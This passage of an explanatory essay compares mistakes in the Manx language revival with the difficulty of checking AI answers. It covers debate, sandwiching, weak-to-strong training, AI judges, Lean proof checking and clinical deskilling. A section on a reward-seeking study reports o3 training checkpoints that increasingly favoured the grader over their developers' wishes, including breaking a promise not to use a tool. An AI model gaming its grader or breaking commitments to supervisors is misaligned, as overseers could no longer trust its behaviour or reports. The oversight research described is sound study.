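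The pronunciation of *kione*, "head", has a similar history. Many people use the northern vowel, as in "cow", although the spelling fits the southern pronunciation better. Most of them don't know much about the old dialects and mix northern and southern features freely.

Learners haven't copied the faint *d* exactly. They use it mainly in certain words, sometimes pronounce it more distinctly than native speakers did, and may leave it out the next time they say the same word. Lewin thinks it survived because it is so recognisably Manx. Emphatic pronouns are just as traditional, but an English speaker can easily overlook them, and some revival speakers haven't fully mastered them. Students learn the genuine *d* in "shedn" and the mistaken *a* in *maynrey* in the same way, by hearing a respected teacher say them.

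### Why the first learners matter so much

A child in a community of native speakers hears the same words from hundreds of people, so one person's mistake rarely spreads. A learner of a revived language may have one teacher and one dictionary. Suppose the first teacher has ten pupils, and each of them later teaches ten others. A mistake by the first teacher can reach all 110 learners, while a mistake by one of the pupils can reach only ten.

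Ó hIfearnáin calls such early activists "founder groups" and argues that they set the kind of language later learners aim for. In earlier research, he found that adult learners tended to treat their own teacher as their main model. In his 2003 survey of 34 of the most fluent Manx speakers, only two thought good Manx had to follow the last traditional speakers. One respondent said that the Manx on the old recordings was mostly no better than today's, and that the people on them didn't talk about modern life.

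The native speakers might have corrected the founders, but they tended to defer to them. Maddrell told Fargher that his Manx was better than his grandfather's. Lewin suspects that such compliments made the revivalists overconfident in their own judgment.

Practical pressures later helped preserve what they had written. Teachers at the Manx-language primary school need words immediately and may not have time to look beyond Fargher's dictionary. Some also worry that revising a familiar term would confuse children and make parents doubt the teaching materials. These concerns are reasonable, but while they delay a correction, more classes learn the mistake and it becomes harder to remove.

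### Hebrew and Breton

Hebrew is by far the most successful revival, and it shows what can happen when the founders' children grow up speaking the new language. Many of the first modern speakers were native Yiddish speakers. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that they could not have revived the Hebrew of the Bible unchanged, and that Israelis now speak a permanent hybrid, which he prefers to call "Israeli". The common greeting *ma nishma* consists of two Hebrew words meaning "what is heard?", and Yiddish *vos hert zikh* has the same literal meaning and use. By this argument, a language can use Hebrew words throughout and still combine them in European ways.

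Critics of the hybrid label object that Hebrew never fell out of use as a written language. Jews used it for letters, legal opinions and poetry for centuries, and for novels and newspapers before the spoken revival, so the founders had much more than ancient texts to draw on. They also point out that modern Hebrew still forms its verbs in the Semitic way, by fitting vowels around a root of consonants. They add that linguists still class English as Germanic even though it took much of its vocabulary from French.

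Few people on either side deny that European languages influenced modern Hebrew. They disagree about how much influence makes a language a hybrid, and more examples like *ma nishma* won't settle that. Zuckermann also makes the stronger claim that any language revived by people who learned it as a second language will inevitably become a hybrid. Lewin finds clear signs of such mixing in Manx, but he doubts that Hebrew is typical. A large generation of native speakers soon fixed the norms of Hebrew, and since then it has changed mostly without anyone planning it, so nobody is going to remove *ma nishma*. Manx has very few new native speakers, and adults keep joining them. Each generation of learners is therefore still part of an extended founding generation and could deliberately change the language, for example by dropping the *quail* rule.

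Breton still has traditional native speakers, mostly older people in rural Brittany, yet learners have moved away from their usage too. Native speakers can do little to correct errors if learners consult each other instead. Many learners reject French words that Breton speakers have used for centuries and replace them with new words or borrowings from other Celtic languages, but they use French sentence patterns and sounds, often without realising it. A foreign word is easier to notice and replace than a foreign accent. Similarly, Fargher objected to English place names in Manx but wrote that the growing English influence on pronunciation needn't worry anyone who wanted Manx to survive.

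### Purists and authenticists

Lewin describes two tendencies among Manx speakers. Purists think that English damaged the language and prefer words with Gaelic roots, even where native speakers used English ones. Authenticists want to follow native speakers as closely as possible, including in their use of English words. In 2000 Phil Gawne, then a Manx language officer, put the purist case unusually frankly, writing that having no native-speaking community had some advantages, including "a general improvement on the grammar" of the native speakers. His best-known example of purist vocabulary was *corran buigh*, "yellow crescent", for "banana".

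Fargher's entry for "depend" shows how this approach can mislead learners. Traditional Manx used *lhie er*, "lie on". Fargher left that out and adapted two example sentences from an English–Irish dictionary without crediting the source. In one, he dropped a verb that Manx grammar requires. Lewin found no evidence that native speakers used either expression. Anyone who trusted the dictionary would have learned two Irish idioms, one of them ungrammatical in Manx, and missed the traditional Manx one.

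Thomson was the leading authenticist of his time, but he also did things that native speakers probably would not have done. When he had to borrow a word, he liked to reshape it as if Manx had borrowed it centuries earlier, which produced *çhellveeish* for "television". His *s'treisht* and his missing *g* show that even a cautious scholar who knew the old texts well could write untraditional Manx.

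The two sides get on much better than their counterparts in Cornwall. Purism remains common, although the authenticists have gained ground now that the evidence is easier to find. According to *Constructing “Traditional Manx”*, speakers often describe new forms as natural language change and care more about people using Manx than about accuracy. A teacher McNulty observed told students both what traditional Manx had and what they would hear nowadays.

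### When an error stops being one

One view is that a form becomes correct once a community adopts it. English speakers used to say "a napron", until people misheard it as "an apron", which is now standard. On this view, *s'treisht lhiam* is correct if Manx speakers understand it, teach it and use it with their children. One of McNulty's interviewees said that present-day Manx is natural because people use it. Communities may also choose to break with the past. People reviving Ngarrindjeri, an Aboriginal language of South Australia, decided to use its words largely with English grammar rather than try to restore the old grammar. They made this change knowingly, so it would be wrong to call the result a mistake.

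The opposing view is that something is lost when speakers depart from traditional usage. Lewin points out that people who use *er-ash* for "back" lose a useful distinction. He also argues that replacing everyday words makes the old texts harder to read, and that a traditional speaker wouldn't have understood *s'treisht lhiam*. "Apron" spread gradually among people who spoke English all day, while some Manx forms began with an editor's decision or misunderstanding. Fargher defended his innovations by saying that living languages constantly change. Lewin replies that ordinary, mostly unconscious change is a poor justification for whatever a dictionary editor decides.

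Both views are partly right. A community can make *ny whaiyl dooinney* correct in today's Manx, but Kneen's description of traditional Manx is still wrong. Whether using the phrase is a mistake also depends on the speaker's aims. In Ó hIfearnáin's survey, about half the respondents considered native idiom essential to good Manx. If someone wants to speak as native speakers did and uses the *quail* rule because a grammar recommended it, they have made a mistake by their own standard. If they learn where the rule came from and decide to keep it, the objection largely disappears.

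### Grammar and drug doses

This argument works only where convention decides what is correct. Grammar, spelling and the meanings of words depend on what a community accepts, but the right dose of a drug depends on the drug's effect on the body. If a handbook gave ten times the safe dose and every doctor followed it, the dose would still poison patients. A simple way to tell the two kinds of correctness apart is to ask whether an answer would become right if everyone adopted it.

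Mistakes about the world usually have noticeable consequences, such as patients falling ill. The *quail* rule had none, because people who used it still understood each other. But consequences help only if someone looks for them. From the 1920s, textbooks said that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and biologists believed it for more than thirty years. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46. The long agreement on 48 had not made it correct, and better microscope preparations could settle the question.

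Today's fluent speakers can judge whether *ny whaiyl dooinney* is acceptable Manx in 2026, because that depends on convention. Whether people said it in 1780 is a matter of historical fact, which present-day agreement can't change. An evaluation that asks present-day speakers what traditional speakers said may therefore count a widespread modern habit as historical evidence.

### Which mechanisms could affect a language model

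Most parallels between Manx learners and language models are only analogies. The best-supported one concerns archaisms. Underwood and colleagues found that models imitating nineteenth-century novels overuse "thee" and "thou". This resembles the revivalists' fondness for old forms, although the novels' language had existed and the models' error was mostly in how often they used the old words.

A model that has read far more English than Manx could plausibly show something similar to English substrate influence. It might use *eh* wherever English has "he", even where the context calls for the emphatic *eshyn*. Each sentence could look fine in isolation, so a tester would have to give the model many sentences with a clear contrast and compare how often it chose the emphatic form with how often traditional writers did.

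Overextension is plausible for a similar reason. A model trained on many examples of *cha nee* and *agh* could combine them as learners did, and it could produce new phrases on the pattern of *s'treisht lhiam*. If a phrase already occurs in modern texts, though, the model may have copied it from a learner rather than invented it.

Purism is a weaker parallel, because revivalists had political and cultural reasons for avoiding English words. A model could still develop the same preference if the people rating its answers rewarded Gaelic-looking vocabulary. Spelling pronunciations matter only for systems that speak. A Manx voice trained on recordings of present-day speakers might copy their long *a* in *maynrey*, whether or not the spelling also affected its pronunciation.

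Mistakes in reference works have the most direct counterpart in AI, since models learn from the same books as people. Luo and colleagues found some evidence of a related problem when they traced modern knowledge in their 1913 model to library records that misdated some texts. For *quail*, a model might be trained on Kneen, Goodwin's textbook, Fargher and Kewley Draskau, along with decades of writing by people who learned from them, and the Manx Bible. The Bible uses *quail* correctly but doesn't explain it, while the grammars explicitly teach the wrong rule, so a model asked to explain the word could easily repeat that rule.

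## Judging models that exceed every living expert

When a model exceeds every living expert, nobody can look up the right answer the way they could look up *quail* in the Manx Bible. Strike-outs by specialists and peer prediction are both meant for this situation, but the best-known proposals are sandwiching, debate and weak-to-strong training.

### Sandwiching

If a method for supervising superhuman models fails, nobody may notice. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing such methods on tasks that human experts can still do. Researchers choose a model whose knowledge is sandwiched between that of ordinary people and that of the experts. The ordinary people then try to get correct answers using the model and the method being tested. The experts take no part until the end, when researchers use their answers to judge the results.

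In an early test in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had participants chat with a model about hard multiple-choice questions. The participants did better than either people or the model alone, both on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped participants find its weak points.

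In *Confirmation bias*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in January 2026, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data and suggested a less flattering explanation, that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's word for it. On the MMLU questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination exposed mistakes, longer conversations should have led to right answers more often.

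A participant who answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a participant knows 20 of the answers, including ten that the model gets wrong. The participant scores 80 by answering those 20 and copying the rest. If a later model misses only one of the 20, the same participant adds one point to the model's score.

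The reanalysis was exploratory, and harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so it doesn't prove that people used this strategy. The reading test showed no such pattern. But when a model exceeds every living expert in a domain, a human judge has little or no extra knowledge to contribute, so a success that might have depended on such knowledge is weak evidence that the method would work there.

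### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and each tries to convince a judge who couldn't solve the problem alone. They hoped that a false answer would have to rest on a false claim somewhere. If the mistake is in step 137 of a long argument, the opponent can point to it, and the judge only has to check that step.

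In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50 per cent. In one of these studies, more capable advisers made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often.

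Ordinary consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer it has been assigned, is easy to beat. In practice, people would ask a model for its own best answer, which researchers call open consultancy. If the model is right 75 per cent of the time, a judge who always believes it is also right 75 per cent of the time. Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy in 2024, using weak language models as judges, and found no consistent overall advantage for debate. Debate did better when the model's own answer was wrong and worse when it was right. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

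In a 2025 study of how debate scales, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters didn't make the judges do worse. But the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a judge might reject a faulty proof because of a harmless step and miss the real error. Judging this way may give wrong verdicts on harder problems. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) published sets of faulty solutions in which experts had marked the errors, so that researchers can check whether a judge found them. They also expect debate to get harder as problems do, because the debaters may rely on hunches they can't fully put into words.

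### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It matters for oversight because people who evaluate a powerful model usually know, or can guess, its answer. The two experiments in *Confirmation bias* tested people in this position.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, chatted with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four questions each person saw. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat, which is much like a one-round debate.

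Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the chat and 71 per cent afterwards. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so people would have done better by copying it. They got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, but got the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

In 20 of the 72 successes, the model happened to argue for the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, the participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. A model that is consistently wrong, or that deceives people competently, wouldn't contradict itself in this way.

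Reading both arguments did not significantly change participants' overall accuracy, but those who read both did better when the model was wrong. This fits Kenton's results for debate. However, the comparison was exploratory, and the participants who read both arguments were worse at judging how confident to be.

The second experiment gave people much more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's written answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the points were likely to help a non-expert.

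After doing their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. One likely reason is that most of the statements in a wrong answer are true. If a legal answer cites four real rules and misapplies one of them, a quick search will confirm that all four exist.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and also averaged 73 per cent. But their scores varied much more. Two of them, at 90 and 88 per cent, beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored only 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that seeing the model's answer pulled both stronger and weaker judges towards its level. If an evaluation depends on a few excellent judges, it might therefore be better to hide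 the model's answer until they have written their own.

All of this evidence comes from models that are now old and questions with only two options. But a review of 106 studies from 2020 to 2023 found a similar pattern more widely. When the AI was better than the people, combining them typically gave worse results than using the AI alone.

### Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

Debate and sandwiching both try to improve the judge. Weak-to-strong training accepts a poor judge and asks how much a strong model can learn from one anyway. A weak model labels a set of questions, mistakes included, and researchers train a strong model on those labels. The weak model stands in for a human supervisor. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between the two models the training closes:

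**Gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)**

The ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 80, the training has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 75 per cent of the gap.

In OpenAI's first experiments, from December 2023, GPT-4 learned from the labels of a model at the level of GPT-2 and outperformed it. With the best training method, it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This is possible because the strong model has already learned a lot about language, so it mainly needs the labels to identify the task. Random mistakes in the labels also have no pattern for it to learn, but if the weak model always made the mistake of following Kneen's rule for *quail*, the strong model would probably learn the rule.

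Calculating the ceiling also requires correct labels, so researchers can measure how much of the gap a student has recovered only on tasks they could have supervised properly themselves. Where models exceed every expert, researchers could train a student but couldn't tell whether it had recovered 75 per cent of the gap or 5. Recchia and colleagues still listed the method as a line of investigation in 2025, but its successes so far justify further study more than trust in a particular model.

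### Stronger judges without the records

If human judges do so poorly, a strong AI judge might do better. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. Some questions asked for a single published measurement, and others for the median efficiency of a large group of cells. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 records of real devices.

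A small open model, Qwen3-14B, answered every question in six set-ups. In the weakest it relied on memory, and in the strongest it searched papers and ran queries on the database. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged all 4,530 answers under three conditions.

| What the judge received besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted, all set-ups | Right answers rejected, all set-ups | Wrong answers accepted, database set-up |
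|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 46.6% |
| Retrieved passages and database queries | 8.9% | 33.2% | 26.0% |
| The correct answer and allowed margin | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The database set-up was the most accurate of the six and also the hardest to judge. Its answers were right 52.6 per cent of the time, but Claude, judging unaided, put the figure at 66.4 per cent. A wrong median usually looks as plausible as the right one. When Claude could see the queries, it caught some of the underlying mistakes, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of a median.

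Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model than Qwen3-14B, had enough ability here but lacked information. With access to the database, it might have calculated many of the answers itself, but Han and colleagues didn't test that. Their results are good evidence that reading an answer carefully can't replace having the data behind it, but weaker evidence about what a judge could do with the right tools.

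The overall averages could have hidden the problem. When Claude had the passages and queries, its verdicts implied that 20.8 per cent of all the answers were right, close to the true 20.4 per cent, because it rejected a third of the right answers and accepted about as many wrong ones. Weaker judges reversed the ranking of the set-ups. Qwen3-14B, judging unaided, ranked the memory-only set-up first, although it was right only 4.2 per cent of the time.

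### How many correct answers a judge can save

Developers could correct a biased judge by measuring its errors on some questions with known answers and adjusting its verdicts on the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (ICLR 2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, even the best correction can't reduce the number of known answers needed by more than half.

The saving depends on the correlation *r* between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With an unlimited supply of verdicts, the share of correct answers saved is *r*². Take a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and a judge whose verdicts are also right 90 per cent of the time:

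- If the judge's only mistakes are rejections of right answers, *r*² is 0.44, so 56 correct answers do the work of 100.
- If its mistakes are evenly split between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, *r*² is 0.20, so 80 are needed.
- If it approves everything, its verdicts are still right 90 per cent of the time, but they save nothing.

Even the first and most favourable case stays below one half, and it approaches one half only as both accuracies approach 100 per cent.

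The limit doesn't apply to the solar-cell study, because the judge there was stronger than the model it judged. But the same calculation gives a saving of only about 31 per cent for Claude's unaided verdicts on all six set-ups, and 16 per cent on the database set-up. People usually most want to evaluate the newest model in a field, and a better judge is least likely to exist for that model.

### A proof of 17 million lines

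Some answers can be checked without anyone's opinion. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the source code of the proof. The code has about 17 million lines, so someone reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months.

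In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly such proofs have become practical. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of combined work.

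The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then, which is a useful check because code with a gap or an invalid step normally fails to compile. Compiling isn't enough on its own, so people also had to verify the statement, the axioms and the checker.

A computer can check that a proof establishes a formula, but a person has to check that the formula means what people think it means. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. This is false in Lean, where zero is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

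If a theorem were mistranslated into Lean as a false statement, nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon come to light. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

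The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge, much as Saussure couldn't have adjusted his theory to suit the Hittite tablets. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the Mathlib statement exactly.

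Other theorems are harder to check. The statement of another famous result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most intricate definitions.

An axiom is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Users can add their own, so someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirms that Alpöge's main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics uses routinely.

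Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to accept or reject each step, and a bug there could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that very few serious bugs turned up for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different people, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. All the checkers accepted Alpöge's proof.

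Sutherland and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models that found the proof. They used separate programs to determine whether the proof was right. Asking Claude instead would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

Verifying the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis doesn't explain *why* the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a guide that tries to turn the proof into ordinary mathematics. Its 265-page draft of 22 November still reduced the central step to 13 assumptions that it didn't prove. Mathematicians could therefore be certain of the result before any of them had written out the argument in full. They can use the theorem straight away, but they will need to understand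 the proof to extend its methods to other problems.

Mathematics suits this kind of check unusually well because people can write down exactly what would count as success before anyone achieves it. Nobody can write a formula whose proof would show that a paragraph is good Manx or that a drug is safe.

### Answers that arrive late or never

Outside mathematics, people can often check a model's answer by experiment. If a model designs a new solar cell, a laboratory can build it and measure its efficiency in an afternoon. But if the model predicts that the cell will last 25 years, the direct test takes 25 years. Engineers can speed up the test with extra heat and light, but they then have to assume that this damages the cell in the same way as normal use.

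Checking forecasts of rare events takes many cases as well as time. Suppose a model puts a dam's chance of failing at 1 in 1,000 a year, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The dam has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next ten years, compared with 99 per cent if the model were right, so ten years without a failure are very weak evidence about which figure is correct. With 1,000 similar dams, about 10 would fail in a decade if the model were right, and nearly 100 if it were wrong. That difference would settle the question, but only after the dams had failed and done terrible harm.

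Outcomes don't always show whether a model's advice was good. If a government follows the advice and no war breaks out, nobody can find out whether one would have broken out otherwise. People can still check the facts and reasoning behind the advice.

Developers who score a model on outcomes will score it mostly on questions that resolve quickly. A good record of predicting prices a month ahead is some evidence of general ability, but it is much weaker evidence that the model's forecasts for 2050 are reliable, because different things matter over decades and the model has never had to correct its mistakes on forecasts that long.

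### When the thing examined adapts to the examiner

The revival of dead languages is a poor guide to AI oversight in one important respect, because its sources were not trained to satisfy the people who check them. The Manx Bible didn't change when Lewin searched it, nor did the Hittite tablets when Kuryłowicz studied them. A living witness like Maddrell may adapt a little to the people he talks to, but an AI model goes through millions of rounds of training that reward the answers its grader prefers.

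Modern language models are trained with rewards from a grader, which is usually a program, such as another model or a set of tests for computer code. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that learned the task and one that learned to satisfy the grader behave identically, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart.

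Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and company leaders who want the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Neither set of documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour:

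**Gap = rate when the grader rewards it and the leaders oppose it − rate when the leaders want it and the grader rewards the opposite**

The gap is negative for a model that follows the leaders and positive for one that follows the grader. Putting the two in conflict matters because, in earlier trials with one authority at a time, models seemed to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

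The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, so none of them was the model that the public used. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap |
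|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could keep its promises, and did so 91 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only that condition would have concluded that the model was very honest.

Because documents about broken promises might affect a model in unexpected ways, the team also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, an invented European law. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later models had simply become better at absorbing documents.

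Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It identified those that pleased the grader or the leaders, but often failed with the one meant to please users, perhaps because that training hadn't fully worked. The main result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere. The method may also stop working if future models recognise that someone has planted the information.

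Still, a substitute judge's blind spots matter more when her ratings are used to train a model. Suppose a partial speaker of Manx notices odd words but misses wrong consonant changes. If she marks a page from an old manuscript, she misses a few errors. If developers train a model on her ratings, the training rewards removing odd words but not correcting the consonants. The model's ratings would rise while its grammar stayed the same or got worse, and she would be unlikely to notice. The participants in the second confirmation-bias experiment had a similar blind spot for wrong answers made up mostly of true statements, and training on their verdicts could reward such answers.

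Lean's checkers leave much less room for this. A model trained to satisfy them has to produce a valid proof or exploit a bug. Breitner knew that some people worried about models exploiting bugs, but he had not seen an AI agent try it unless someone had asked it to. Programmers can also find and fix bugs in a proof checker, but no one can similarly fix the fatigue of a human judge who has read a long list of plausible answers.

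## How judges and clean records are lost, and what can be saved

A tired judge recovers after a rest, but one who has stopped practising may not regain the skill, and if a judge retires without training a successor, there is nobody left to ask. Most fields still have competent people, so there is time to study how their skills disappear and what might preserve them.

### Doctors who got used to AI

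In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Nobody can count the adenomas a doctor misses, so clinics track the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors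 had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

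The clinics' workload changed along with their use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre in 2025 that this extra work might explain the result. Hurried doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took.

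The results for examinations *with* AI add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, but if AI helps as much as earlier trials suggest, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors had lost enough skill or attention to cancel out the help, or something else had lowered the rate for everyone.

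The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more examinations, two-thirds of them by the five women. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which would also happen if chance had raised those clinics' rates that autumn. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

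A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for direct evidence that using AI makes doctors worse without it and found only this study. In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

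| Doctors | Before AI | While AI was in use | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, working without AI | 28.4% | 22.4% | – |
| Poland, working with AI | – | 25.3% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% (with AI) | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% (with AI) | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The result doesn't rule out a modest loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 per cent. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

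Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A doctor who expects help may look less carefully when there is none, then start looking carefully again once the help is gone for good. That would be a lapse in attention, which is much less serious than losing the ability to recognize an adenoma.

People who learn with AI from the beginning might never acquire the skill. The little evidence on this is reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

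Even a temporary lapse matters for evaluation. AI seems to add about three points when compared with the Polish doctors' unassisted work in the same months, but to take away about three when compared with their work before it arrived. A clinic that wants to know how well its doctors manage alone should therefore measure this before installing the system.

### Can a technology be forgotten?

Some of what an expert knows never gets written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and perhaps nobody can. Documents therefore can't fully store it or pass it on.

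In 1995 the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in the American Journal of Sociology that nuclear weapons design depends on knowledge that isn't written down. Designers used computer simulations, but these were approximations, and people had to judge when to trust them. They learned this from older colleagues and by comparing their predictions with real test explosions. If testing stopped and the designers retired without successors, that judgment would be lost even if the documents survived. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". A later government could still build them, but it would have to rediscover much of the work.

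According to their summary in The Independent, the first bomb designers badly underestimated this work and expected the hard part to be producing the uranium or plutonium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

There is also evidence against the argument. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years, they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. This is a strong result, but nobody built the bomb, and whenever the physicists wanted an experiment done, experienced staff told them how it would probably have turned out. The argument is about cases where no such staff are left.

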